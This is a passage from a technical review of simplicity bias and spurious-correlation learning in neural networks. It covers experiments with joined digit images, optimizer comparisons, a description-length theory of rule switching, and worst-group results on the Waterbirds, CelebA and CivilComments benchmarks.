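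Lim and colleagues show that a linear network gives more weight to features shared by large groups of examples. If examples scatter around their group's center about as widely as the centers lie from zero, a group with 45% of the data gets about 6.5 times the weight of a group with 5%. If the scatter is a tenth as wide, it gets only about 1.2 times the weight. This need not contradict the finding that linear networks have little bias. Lim and colleagues analyze the linear rule with the lowest squared error on such data, so its preference for large groups comes from the imbalance in the data and not from how easy a cue is to extract. Hermann and colleagues subtract that kind of reliance when they measure bias.

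### Weaker correlations and harder tasks

Amplification leaves the core cue as simple as the spurious one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, vary the complexity of the cues instead. Each example is a string of +1s and −1s. The core cue depends on one set of positions, the spurious cue on another, and the remaining positions are noise. In one version, each cue is a parity, so its value depends on whether its set contains an odd or even number of −1s. Parities over more positions are much harder to learn, so the researchers can make either cue more complex by enlarging its set. They also choose *λ*, the share of training examples in which the two cues agree. At 0.5 the cues are unrelated, and at 1 they always agree.

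One study trained small networks on a continuous stream of new examples and measured how long each took to learn the core cue. Learning took longer when the spurious cue was simpler or more strongly correlated with the core cue. A spurious cue almost as complex as the core cue still caused some delay. Strengthening the correlation had little effect up to a threshold, after which the delay grew suddenly. Even when the cues agreed in 99% of examples, the networks eventually learned the core cue perfectly.

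Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation for the delay. Once part of the network has learned the spurious cue, the remaining errors push the rest of it to learn the core cue. The more often the spurious cue is right, the less error remains. Under their assumptions, the push toward the core cue is 4*λ*(1 − *λ*) times what it would be if the cues were unrelated, where *λ* is the share of examples in which the cues agree. This factor is 0.75 when the cues agree in 75% of examples, 0.36 at 90%, 0.19 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%. It is zero at 100%, as in the original Dominoes images.

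The formula applies to one stage of learning in an idealized network, and a real network could still pick up some of the core cue before it has fully learned the spurious one. It may explain why results at 100% are a poor guide to results at 95%. When the push toward the core cue is weak, a network needs more time to learn it, which a constant supply of new examples allows. With a fixed dataset, the network may instead fit the exceptions without learning the core cue, and Qiu and colleagues did find worse performance when they limited the data.

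Qiu and colleagues also say that the benchmarks commonly used to test remedies have a "crucial dataset bias" toward spurious cues that are much simpler than the core cue. In those benchmarks, a network learns the spurious cue in an early burst and the core cue later. When they made the two cues closer in complexity, the network learned them at the same time.

*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that the difficulty of the core task matters too. It uses an artificial dataset called Windmill, in which researchers can make the boundary between the classes more or less twisted. When the boundary was simple, networks did not rely on the spurious cue, even if it was strongly linked to the core cue. When network capacity (roughly, how complicated a function a network can represent) was fixed, reliance grew as the boundary became more complex. Increasing capacity reduced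 that reliance.

This result and the finding that deeper networks have a larger shortcut bias come from different tasks, which may explain the apparent conflict. In Hermann and colleagues' main experiments, the core cue was as simple as the spurious cue and only smaller in scale, so there was no hard cue for extra depth to make learnable. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, the core cue was complicated, and a small network may have been unable to represent it. On natural photographs, a larger network could help if the core cue is too complex for a smaller one and hurt if the core cue is only faint.

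### A brighter pixel and a different optimizer

These experiments changed the cues and, in some cases, the network. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) also changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's settings during training. It compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the settings in a direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples, with Muon, a newer method that makes the steps in different directions about equally large.

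In a simplified linear network, SGD learns the strongest pattern in the data first and then the weaker ones. Learning time is inversely proportional to a pattern's strength, so a pattern four times as strong takes a quarter of the time. A simplified version of Muon learns all patterns at the same speed from the start, so the weaker ones finish first. Dragutinović and colleagues describe SGD's one-by-one order as a form of simplicity bias, and say that Muon loses it.

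They tested the consequences on MNIST digits, using small convolutional networks. In every training image they lit up one extra pixel, in a different position for each of the ten digits, so the digit's shape and the pixel were both perfect cues. They then tested the networks on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in a different digit's position.

At the standard pixel brightness, the SGD network relied on the digit alone for longer than the Muon network did. By the time the Muon network reached its best accuracy on images without the pixel, it was already using the pixel noticeably. On the conflicting images, the final SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, and the Muon network did the opposite. The SGD network still followed the digit more often after 100 passes through the data, ten times the normal length. Both networks had learned both cues, since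 a simple classifier trained on the last layer of either network could recover each cue perfectly, but they differed in how much weight each cue had in the decision.

Dragutinović and colleagues then changed the brightness of the pixel. With a faint pixel, SGD was more accurate on plain digits than Muon, but the order reversed as the pixel got brighter. SGD favors the strongest pattern, which steers the network away from the pixel when the digit is stronger and toward it when the pixel is stronger. Muon learns both at once, which is worse in the first case and better in the second. Adam, another common optimizer, also did worse than SGD at the standard brightness. On Shah and colleagues' artificial blocks, however, networks relied on the simplest block whichever optimizer trained them.

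This is direct evidence against treating simplicity bias as harmful in itself, though it comes from a tiny network, an easy task and an artificial cue. It also shows that everyday ideas of simplicity can be misleading. A person would find it much simpler to tell which pixel is lit than to recognize a digit, but the SGD network found a digit that covers many pixels easier to use than a single pixel until the pixel became bright enough.

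The comparison across brightness levels uses each network's peak accuracy on images without the pixel. Someone who lacks such images cannot tell when to stop training, so they may get lower accuracy.

Dragutinović and colleagues also left the pixel out of 5% or 10% of the training images. This was enough to teach the network to manage without the pixel, and all three optimizers reached almost perfect peak accuracy on plain digits. On images with a misplaced pixel, SGD still did better when the pixel was faint, and a brighter pixel still hurt it more than it hurt the other two. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment, mismatches in about 5% of the joined images did not get the network to use the photographs properly. One likely reason for the difference is that handwritten digits are far easier to learn than CIFAR photographs.

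### One corner of the space

In the original Dominoes images, the easy cue's predictivity, redundancy and availability are all at an extreme of the range these experiments cover. The result changes when they are less extreme. A few training images where the easy cue does not match the label give a network some reason to learn the core cue, and if the planted cue is faint enough, the network's preference for the strongest pattern favors the core cue.

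Severe over-reliance is also easier to notice away from the corner. In the worked example, a network that used only the spurious cue would score 75% on familiar data instead of 92.6%, which would give its developer good reason to look for a better one. With joined images, a network that uses only the digit scores 100%, so its developer gets no such warning. The accuracy drop at that corner is not an estimate of the drop to expect when a cue is right 85% or 95% of the time.

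Models can still over-rely on the easier cue away from that corner, however. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, neither cue was perfect, the core cue was more predictive, and the noise in the two was only partly correlated, yet models still favored the more available cue. The difference in availability doesn't have to be extreme. The circle that biased the ResNet-18 had four times as many pixels as the square, the same ratio as background to bird in a photograph where the bird fills a fifth of the frame. Milder over-reliance, like the equal weighting in the worked example, can also go unnoticed.

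## Theory: when a preference for simple rules picks the reliable cue

Predictivity, availability and the amount of data all affect which cue a network uses, but the experiments with adjustable cues don't show how much of one makes up for a lack of another. Marty and colleagues, who ran the watermark experiment, propose treating learning as compression, so that all three can be measured on one scale, in bits.

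### Learning as the shortest description

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same images, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In a two-class task, she could send one bit per label. She could also send a rule for predicting labels from images, and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. If the rule gives the true label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. That is zero when the rule is certain and right, and one bit when it gives both classes equal probability. But the rule also takes bits to describe. The minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor, favors the rule with the smallest total number of bits for the rule and the labels.

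Marty and colleagues assume that a trained network behaves as if it had chosen this rule. Some bits per label are unavoidable if the image does not settle the label, and they are the same for every rule, so they drop out of the comparison. What remains is

total cost = bits to describe the rule + *N* × excess bits per label

where *N* is the number of training examples. The description is a fixed cost, while the excess grows with the data. With few examples, a simple rule wins even if it is often wrong. With enough examples, the most accurate rule wins, however complicated it is.

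Excess bits are another way to express predictivity. In a two-class task where the image fully determines the label, a rule based on a cue that is right 75% of the time has an excess of about 0.81 bits per label. The excess falls to 0.29 bits at 95% accuracy and 0.08 bits at 99%.

### How to measure the cost of a rule

Listing a network's parameters, the obvious way to describe it, gives absurd results. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) reports that this takes more than 428 million bits for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Sending all 50,000 labels without a model takes 166,000 bits.

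Prequential coding, which never sends the settings, gave much better results. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a network design and a training procedure. Alice sends the first few labels uncompressed, and both train identical networks on those labels. They use these networks to encode and decode the next block of labels, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has every label. Bob can then train the same final network as Alice. This took 45,300 bits for CIFAR-10 and only 4,100 for the 60,000 labels of MNIST.

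To estimate how many bits the rule alone takes, Marty and colleagues subtract from the total the bits that the final network would have needed for the same labels. The remainder is the extra bits used because the network predicted badly while still learning. For example, if a network averages 0.6 bits per label over its first 1,000 examples and then settles at 0.1, its rule takes about 500 bits. In this sense, a simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples. To find how many bits a rule based on a single cue takes, they shuffle all the other cues in the training images and train networks on the result.

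*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction and calls it a useful starting point but "not rigorous". Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, have since proved part of what was missing. For networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the extra bits are, on average, an upper limit on the description length of the trained settings. The true description length may therefore be lower than the estimate. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, show that a closely related measure can be negative if training continues so long that predictions on new data get worse. The dataset size at which one rule overtakes another is proportional to the difference between their description lengths, so if the estimated difference is twice the true one, the predicted switching point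 will also be twice too high.

### Two scenarios and the window between them

Marty and colleagues consider two scenarios. In scenario A, the spurious rule is simpler than the reliable one but less accurate on the training data. With little data, a network learns the spurious rule. It switches to the reliable rule once there is enough data for that rule's accuracy to make up for its longer description. The switch takes more data if the reliable rule is much more complex, and less if it is much more accurate. Collecting training data from more varied sources can widen the gap in accuracy, so that the network switches with less data.

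In scenario B, the reliable rule is the simpler one. A more complex rule uses every available cue, including signs of which source an image came from, and is more accurate on the training data as a result. Simplicity bias keeps the network using the reliable rule until the dataset is large enough to justify the complex one, which may fail on images from a new source. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can therefore make a network more robust.

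When the alternatives are a simpler spurious rule and a more complex rule that uses all the cues, a preference for simple rules picks the reliable rule over a range of dataset sizes. For example, suppose that the spurious rule takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.3 bits per label, the reliable rule takes 2,000 bits and has an excess of 0.1, and the rule that uses all the cues takes 20,000 bits and has no excess.

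| Rule | Total at 1,000 labels | Total at 50,000 labels | Total at 500,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | **400** | 15,100 | 150,100 |
| Reliable | 2,100 | **7,000** | 52,000 |
| All cues | 20,000 | 20,000 | **20,000** |

The reliable rule takes 1,900 more bits to describe than the spurious one but saves 0.2 bits per label, so its total description length becomes shorter after 9,500 labels. The rule that uses all the cues takes another 18,000 bits and saves another 0.1 bits per label, so its total becomes shorter than the reliable rule's after 180,000 labels.

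There may be no window in which the network uses the reliable rule alone. If that rule took more than about 13,400 bits to describe, the network would switch directly from the spurious rule to the rule that uses all the cues, at about 66,000 labels. There is also no window if the spurious rule is both simpler and more accurate on the training data, as when a photograph's background predicts the label better than the animal's shape does. More data may then lead a network to use both background and shape, but never shape alone.

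### Why more data does not help with the joined images

In the Dominoes images, the digit and the photograph both predict the label, so the excess is zero for each. With the same description lengths as before, the digit rule takes 100 bits in total and the photograph rule takes 2,000, so the digit rule is 1,900 bits shorter whatever the size of the dataset. This account therefore predicts that networks will ignore the photographs, even with more data of the same kind.

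A few exceptions are enough to change the prediction. If the digit is wrong in 1% of the images and the photograph is always right, the photograph rule is preferred after about 23,500 labels. If the digit is wrong in 5%, the photograph rule is preferred after about 6,600.

The number of labels needed depends on how many bits it takes to learn the harder cue, and Blier and Ollivier's figures allow a rough estimate for the ten-class version. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that a network still relied mostly on the digit when about 5% of the images were mismatched. Over 50,000 images, a rule that uses only the digit would need about 26,000 bits, of which about 22,000 correct the mismatches and 4,000 go to learning the digits. A rule that uses only the photographs would need about 45,000, so the theory agrees with their result. At that size, the photographs would become the better choice only if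 roughly one image in ten were mismatched. The estimate is crude because it mixes results from different networks and ignores rules that use both halves of the image.

### Learning a cue is easier than preferring it

The compression account could also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a linear block that was right only 95% of the time rather than on complex blocks that were always right. Suppose a network guesses at random on its first 1,000 examples of a two-class task and then predicts perfectly from the harder cue. Encoding the labels this way takes 1,000 bits. An easy rule that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits per label, so if describing the rule itself takes no bits, it gives the shorter code until about 3,500 examples. If the easy rule is right 99% of the time, it gives the shorter code until about 12,400. By this measure, the easy rule is preferable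 over a wide range of dataset sizes in which a network could learn the harder cue.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, reach a similar result by a different route. They follow the steps of training in a network with one hidden layer, without assuming that networks compress anything. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label depends on whether the first two numbers differ. The third number matches the label in most examples. They prove that the network learns to use the third number first, and that its influence grows exponentially. The network then almost stops learning the true rule because, as in Qiu and colleagues' explanation, little error is left to drive learning. If the exceptions are rare enough, the network ends up wrong on nearly all of them, even after training on about as many examples as it would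 need to learn the true rule without the third number.

The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar provide simulations and a simplified analysis of one neuron, in which the true rule eventually overtakes the spurious cue. By their formula, this takes more than four times as long with 1% exceptions as with 10%, and about 30 times as long with 0.1%. Even after the true rule overtakes the spurious cue, the simulated networks retain both, with some neurons specializing in each. The learner that Marty and colleagues describe instead replaces one rule with another.

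Language models can also learn a feature without preferring it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a language model, to sort sentences into two classes. In the training sentences, a grammatical cue (such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing") always agreed with a superficial one (such as whether "the" comes before "a"). They tested the model on sentences where the cues conflicted. Versions pretrained on little text could already detect the grammatical cues but mostly followed the superficial ones. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words preferred grammar with any regularity, and it needed few or no conflicting examples added to the training set to do so.

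Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because a pretrained network has already absorbed much of the structure that a complex rule depends on. On this account, learning the rule takes fewer additional bits, so the network can come to prefer the reliable rule with less data. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) had similarly suggested, in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, that a model may need little or no explicit signal to prefer a structural cue if it can extract that cue as easily as a superficial one. They cautioned that they had not shown the relationship to be causal.

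### The test on digits, colors and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on a modified Colored MNIST. In scenario A, the digit's shape always gave the right label, and its color did so 75% of the time.

In scenario B, 15% of the labels are flipped, so shape predicts the label only 85% of the time. Half the images come from each of two sources, and the colors have opposite meanings in the two, so color alone is useless. Each image also has one of its source's 50 watermarks. A network that memorizes all 100 watermarks can identify the source, and the source and color together always give the label.

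Marty and colleagues estimated the cost of each rule and predicted the dataset size at which the network would switch rules. They then trained networks on datasets of many sizes and shuffled one cue at a time in the test images to see which one the networks relied on more. They repeated this with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. When the color cue was less reliable, networks stopped relying on color at smaller dataset sizes. When there were more watermarks, they kept relying on the digit's shape up to larger dataset sizes.

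This strongly supports the formula's trade-off between description cost and accuracy, though in a setting that suits it. The images are semi-synthetic, and the networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, because each cost estimate requires training many networks from scratch. The candidate rules also use separate sets of cues, so the theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the real networks changed gradually and probably used some of both cues near the switching point. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that natural tasks usually have several partly predictive cues that interact, and that they have not yet extended the theory to such tasks.

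The method also requires isolating each cue. The researchers could shuffle the colors without changing the digits because they had added the colors themselves. They could not do this with the cues in a natural photograph. The theory can explain why a network trained on natural photographs relies on the background, but it would be hard to predict from it the dataset size at which the network will stop relying on it.

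### Which scenario natural data resemble

In this account, whether simplicity bias helps or harms depends on the relative complexity and accuracy of the available rules, and researchers make opposite assumptions about these. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) argue that the more complex a task is, the more likely accidental patterns in the data are to be simpler than the real mechanism. If so, hard natural tasks resemble scenario A, and the problem is worse with smaller datasets.

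Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, assume instead that the rule that generalizes is the simplest one that fits the training data. They prove that a method that penalizes complexity then finds this rule, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* examples if the rule is simpler than its rivals by a clear margin. Their evidence for the assumption comes from small networks trained to copy three numbers from input to output. The networks that copied correctly on unfamiliar inputs had smaller weights, their measure of simplicity, than those that did not. But Ge and colleagues had deliberately trained the other networks to give wrong answers on those inputs, which meant learning an additional and often arbitrary pattern, so it is hardly surprising that these networks were more complex. The experiment was designed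 so that the reliable rule was the simple one, much as the Dominoes images were designed so that it was not.

Which scenario a dataset belongs to also depends on the network and its training. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports an experiment with the artificial strings that Qiu and colleagues designed, in which a simple spurious cue competes with a complex core cue. Networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the spurious cue, while networks trained with Adam on the same data used the core cue more and had significantly higher test accuracy.

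A single dataset can also contain both kinds of spurious cue. In photographs of cows from several countries, grass might be a simple cue that a network abandons as the dataset grows, while small differences between the countries' cameras might be a complex cue that it picks up only later. Adding photographs would then fix the first problem but eventually create the second. Marty and colleagues did not estimate the complexity of cues in any natural dataset, so their results do not show where the window would lie for such photographs, or whether it would exist.

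## Benchmarks between the artificial and the natural: Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments

Researchers who study shortcuts mostly use datasets that lie between the joined digits and ordinary data. Three of the most common are Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Their photographs or comments are real, the easy cue is partly reliable, and researchers know which examples go against it. Papers often report results on the three side by side, but only Waterbirds has a planted cue, and that cue is much more strongly correlated with the label than the cue in CelebA.

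### How researchers made them

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are forests. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test images, half of each kind of bird are on water and half are on land, so the background doesn't help predict the kind of bird.

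CelebA is the set of celebrity photographs that Hermann and colleagues used to predict attractiveness. Sagawa and colleagues chose hair color (blond or not) as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Nobody edited the pictures or chose the proportions of the groups. About 44% of the training photographs show non-blond women, 41% non-blond men, 14% blond women and just under 1% blond men. The test photographs come from the same source.

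In CivilComments, a model must classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Annotations record whether each comment mentions men, women, LGBT people, Black people, white people, Christians, Muslims or another religion. Combining these eight mentions with the two labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several kinds of people. The mentions are a weak cue, and they have no single location because writers can use many words to refer to the same people.

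In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including these three. They measured the correlation between cue and label by normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. In the table, the values for Waterbirds and CelebA can be calculated from the group sizes.

| Dataset | Label | Cue | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group | Strength of correlation |
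|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land scene | 4,795 | Landbirds on land, 3,498 (73.0%) | Waterbirds on land, 56 (1.2%) | About 0.67 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | Women not blond, 71,629 (44.0%) | Blond men, 1,387 (0.9%) | About 0.1 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mentions of eight identity groups | 148,304 | 31,282 (21.1%) | 1,003 (0.7%) | Not classed as a spurious correlation |

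In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, whereas calling every bird a landbird is right 77% of the time. Gender is a poor predictor in CelebA. Calling all women blond and all men not blond is right only 55% of the time, whereas calling nobody blond is right 85% of the time. But about 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men, so gender can still change the prediction when the hair is hard to judge. Yang and colleagues classify CivilComments as a case of uneven group and class sizes.

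None of the three benchmarks has the complete redundancy of the original Dominoes images. In Waterbirds, 240 training images go against the background cue, so a network that uses only the background misclassifies them.

### Why ordinary training scores so differently between papers

In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds and on CelebA. It classified almost every training image correctly, including the exceptions. Its average accuracy on new images was still high, but its accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. The network had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that worked well on new ones.

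Others have since repeated this baseline with different results. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, got 74.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the same kind of network. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, got 57.3%. The table gives average and then worst-group accuracy, in percent, for ordinary training.

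| Source | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard settings | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 | Not tested |
| Sagawa and colleagues, tuned settings | 97.0 / 63.7 | 94.9 / 47.8 | Not tested |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 98.1 / 74.9 | 95.3 / 46.9 | 92.1 / 55.6 |
| Yang and colleagues (worst group only) | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 |
| Kumar | 85.8 / 57.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

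Kumar's average is low only because it is calculated differently. Kumar counts every Waterbirds test image equally, and in half of them the background conflicts with the bird. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data. Weighted that way, Kumar's network scores about 97.0%, the same as theirs.

Training length is one of the more substantial reasons that worst-group scores differ. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped after a single pass through the Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. With long training and a heavy penalty on large weights, it was 21.3%. Average accuracy was above 93% in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the average would hardly notice the low worst-group accuracy. Simplicity bias would predict the early result, because the network has had time to learn the background but not the bird. With the heavy penalty, the network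 got only 35.7% of the worst group right even on the training images.

The rule for choosing among versions of a model also affects the worst-group score. Across the methods they tested, Yang and colleagues compared various selection rules with an ideal one that picks the version with the best worst-group score. Relative to that ideal, choosing by overall accuracy lowered the score by 18.6 points on CelebA and 13.7 on CivilComments. Choosing by accuracy on the worse of the two classes lowered it by 5.0 points on CelebA and 3.2 on CivilComments.

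Worst-group scores also vary by chance because the worst groups are small. For the tuned CelebA baseline, Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points from the limited number of test photographs alone. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and their Waterbirds baseline varied by 4.7 points. Kumar reports a single run. The studies also differ in smaller ways. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues randomly cropped training images, and Sagawa and colleagues did not. Because scores vary so much with the training recipe, no single worst-group score can serve as an estimate of the harm from simplicity bias.

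Kumar's main result is a way to find the exceptions without group labels. He blurred every training image and noted whether the trained network changed its prediction. The prediction flipped for about 70% of the images in which the bird and the background conflicted, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Retraining on a balanced mix of flipped and unflipped images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Balancing with the true group labels gave 85.8%.

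Kumar takes the flips as a sign that the network had memorized the exceptions individually. But the blur removes fine detail and keeps color and coarse structure, so it probably damages the bird more than the forest behind it. A network that had learned to recognize birds might also switch to the label that matches the background once the bird became hard to see.

### Retraining only the last layer

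A network can fail on the exceptions either because it never learned to recognize the core feature or because it gives that feature too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues devised a simple way to tell which. They train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with one trained on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. The rest of the network stays the same, so any improvement must come from features it already had.

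Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell by four to five points on each.

They also made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and tested the networks on ordinary images and on birds on a plain gray background.

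| Match between background and bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

A network trained only on birds against gray reached 95.5% on the gray test images. The networks could therefore recognize the birds almost as well as if they had trained without backgrounds, but a conflicting background outweighed the bird in many images. Some of their ability to recognize birds probably predates their training on Waterbirds, because they were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds.

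The group's experiments on joined images avoid this problem because the networks start from random weights. The top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which defines the label, is a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The top digit matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, much as Shah and colleagues had found.

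Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a new classifier on each network's features, using images in which the two halves were unrelated. At 95% and 99%, it identified the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone, even for cars and trucks. The networks had therefore learned the core feature well even when only one training image in a hundred was mismatched. At 100%, the classifier still did well on the 7s and 9s and on the clothing, but not on the vehicles.

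The result at 100% is hard to interpret because features learned from one kind of picture can help with another. To check for this, the researchers trained networks on the top digits alone and then fitted the new classifier in the same way. It scored 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothing and 61.4% on the vehicles, although those networks had never seen a bottom half. The networks trained on joined images at 100% clearly beat this check only on the 7s and 9s, with 99%. For clothing and vehicles, there is no evidence that they learned anything from the bottom half.

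These findings are compatible with those of Tsoy and Konstantinov, whose network still relied mostly on the digit when 5% of the images were mismatched. Their task had ten classes instead of two, and a network can represent a photograph well while giving it little weight in its predictions. The harm is smaller if the network has learned the features but underweights them, because a small balanced dataset and a few minutes of computing can then repair much of the damage. If it hasn't learned them, the whole network needs retraining.

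The benefit of last-layer retraining depends on the kind of imbalance in the data. Yang and colleagues tested a related procedure that balances the examples only while training the last layer. It raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was a spurious correlation and by 11.9 points where it was uneven class sizes, but it did not help where the main problem was that some identity groups or other attributes were rare. They also found that larger and more varied pretraining datasets consistently raised worst-group accuracy on images.

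### Is simplicity the cause?

The usual explanation for the failures on Waterbirds is that backgrounds are simpler than birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks to identify the scene, with the bird as the spurious feature. If backgrounds were much easier to extract, the bird should have had little effect on accuracy. Instead, the networks relied on the bird about as much as they had relied on the background in the original task. When the spurious feature matched the label in 95% of training images, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the reversed task and 73.8% on the original. With a 100% match, it was 36.1% and 38.4%.

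This suggests that the bird and the background are about equally available to a pretrained ResNet-50, and that its reliance on the background comes mostly from the correlation with the label. Hermann and colleagues found that the background was more available, but their main experiments used networks trained from scratch on 1,200 images. The background is statistically useful even to a pretrained network that recognizes the harder class of bird about 94% of the time, because the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time.

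Much of the problem in CelebA comes from the rarity of blond hair. When Yang and colleagues sampled equal numbers of blond and non-blond photographs during training, without using gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.6% to 74.1%. Balancing the two kinds of bird in Waterbirds raised it only from 69.1% to 70.0%. A gender shortcut therefore does not fully explain the CelebA result, because the network had also learned to predict "not blond" when in doubt.

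Lim and colleagues' kernel analysis found that the labels a network wrongly learns line up with the directions it learns fastest, which seems to support simplicity as the cause. They also mapped which pixels matter to those directions in a small convolutional network. In Waterbirds, these pixels were concentrated in the background. In CelebA, they were concentrated at the edges of the face or in the background behind it, rather than in the hair. So CelebA may contain several easy cues, and "gender" may be a convenient name for the group. Lim and colleagues warn that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates.

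Their measure also mixes simplicity with group size. In their linear analysis, a direction is learned faster if the cue is larger in the input or if more of the training images share it. A background shared by 95% of waterbirds would therefore score higher because it is common, even if it were no easier to see than the bird. Lim and colleagues also show that limiting the size of the network's outputs, a known remedy for shortcuts, does not change the decision boundary of a linear network trained on squared error. This fits their view that the imbalance in the data is enough to produce the shortcut.

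### Harm with balanced data and no shortcut

Models can favor what is easy even when a dataset has no spurious cue. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, use "simplicity bias" in a slightly different sense, to mean a tendency to favor easy groups of examples over hard ones. They ask whether training on two groups together produces a wider accuracy gap between them than training on each separately.

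Their controlled test uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Flowers and aquatic mammals are easy to tell apart, while medium-sized mammals and carnivores are hard. They merged the two pairs into a single two-class task. Each class contained one category from each pair, with equal numbers of images throughout, so knowing which pair an image came from gives no hint of its class. The amplification factor is the accuracy gap between the pairs after joint training, divided by the gap after separate training. Across 30 such tasks it was 1.19, plus or minus 0.12, for a ResNet-18, so a 10-point gap would grow to about 12 points. For LeNet, a much smaller network, the factor was 0.84, so joint training narrowed the gap.

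Two case studies suggest that the effect can widen accuracy gaps between groups of people. FairFace contains photographs of faces labelled with perceived race and age. Bell and Sagun gave every race group the same number of images and the same spread of ages, then trained a ResNet-18 to predict age. Accuracy was lowest on faces labelled as Black, and in all but one comparison with another group the gap was wider than separate training would predict. Joint training always shifted the gaps in favor of faces labelled as white. Adding more photographs of faces labelled as Black, or showing the existing ones more often in training, reduced the accuracy gap. On Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects labelled with the family's income, joint training widened the gap between the poorest quarter of households and the others, though Bell and Sagun could not fully balance the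 types of object.

Simplicity bias is a less certain cause of this than the paper's title suggests. Bell and Sagun expected a stronger penalty on large weights to worsen the effect, but it made no difference. A penalty on how sharply the outputs respond to the input brought the factor below 1 at every setting, including settings meant to push the network toward simpler functions. Merging the pairs also creates new confusions. For example, aquatic mammals end up in the opposite class from one of the two groups of land animals, and that confusion would hurt the hard pair even if the network had no preference for easy examples.

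The finding is still relevant to planted benchmarks because they could not have detected it. In the joined images, no group is inherently harder than the rest, and no loss appears until the test data change. Bell and Sagun describe a harm that occurs on data just like the training data. That harm is modest in their controlled test, but a benchmark designed around a scrambled cue would measure it as zero.

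### Whether the cues are really spurious

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds so that water is a spurious feature. The correlation between waterbirds and water, like the one between cows and grass, also exists in nature, since ducks and gulls spend much of their time on or near water. The test set is good for detecting reliance on the background, but half of its seabirds and waterfowl appear in forests, which is unlike any place where someone would use a bird classifier.

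Gender in CelebA is spurious in a different sense. Hair color is visible in the photograph, and gender doesn't make hair blond. But the correlation between them is real and holds in both the training and test photographs, so a model that uses gender to settle doubtful cases gains accuracy on average. The objection is that it misclassifies more blond men, which is unfair to them even if conditions never change.

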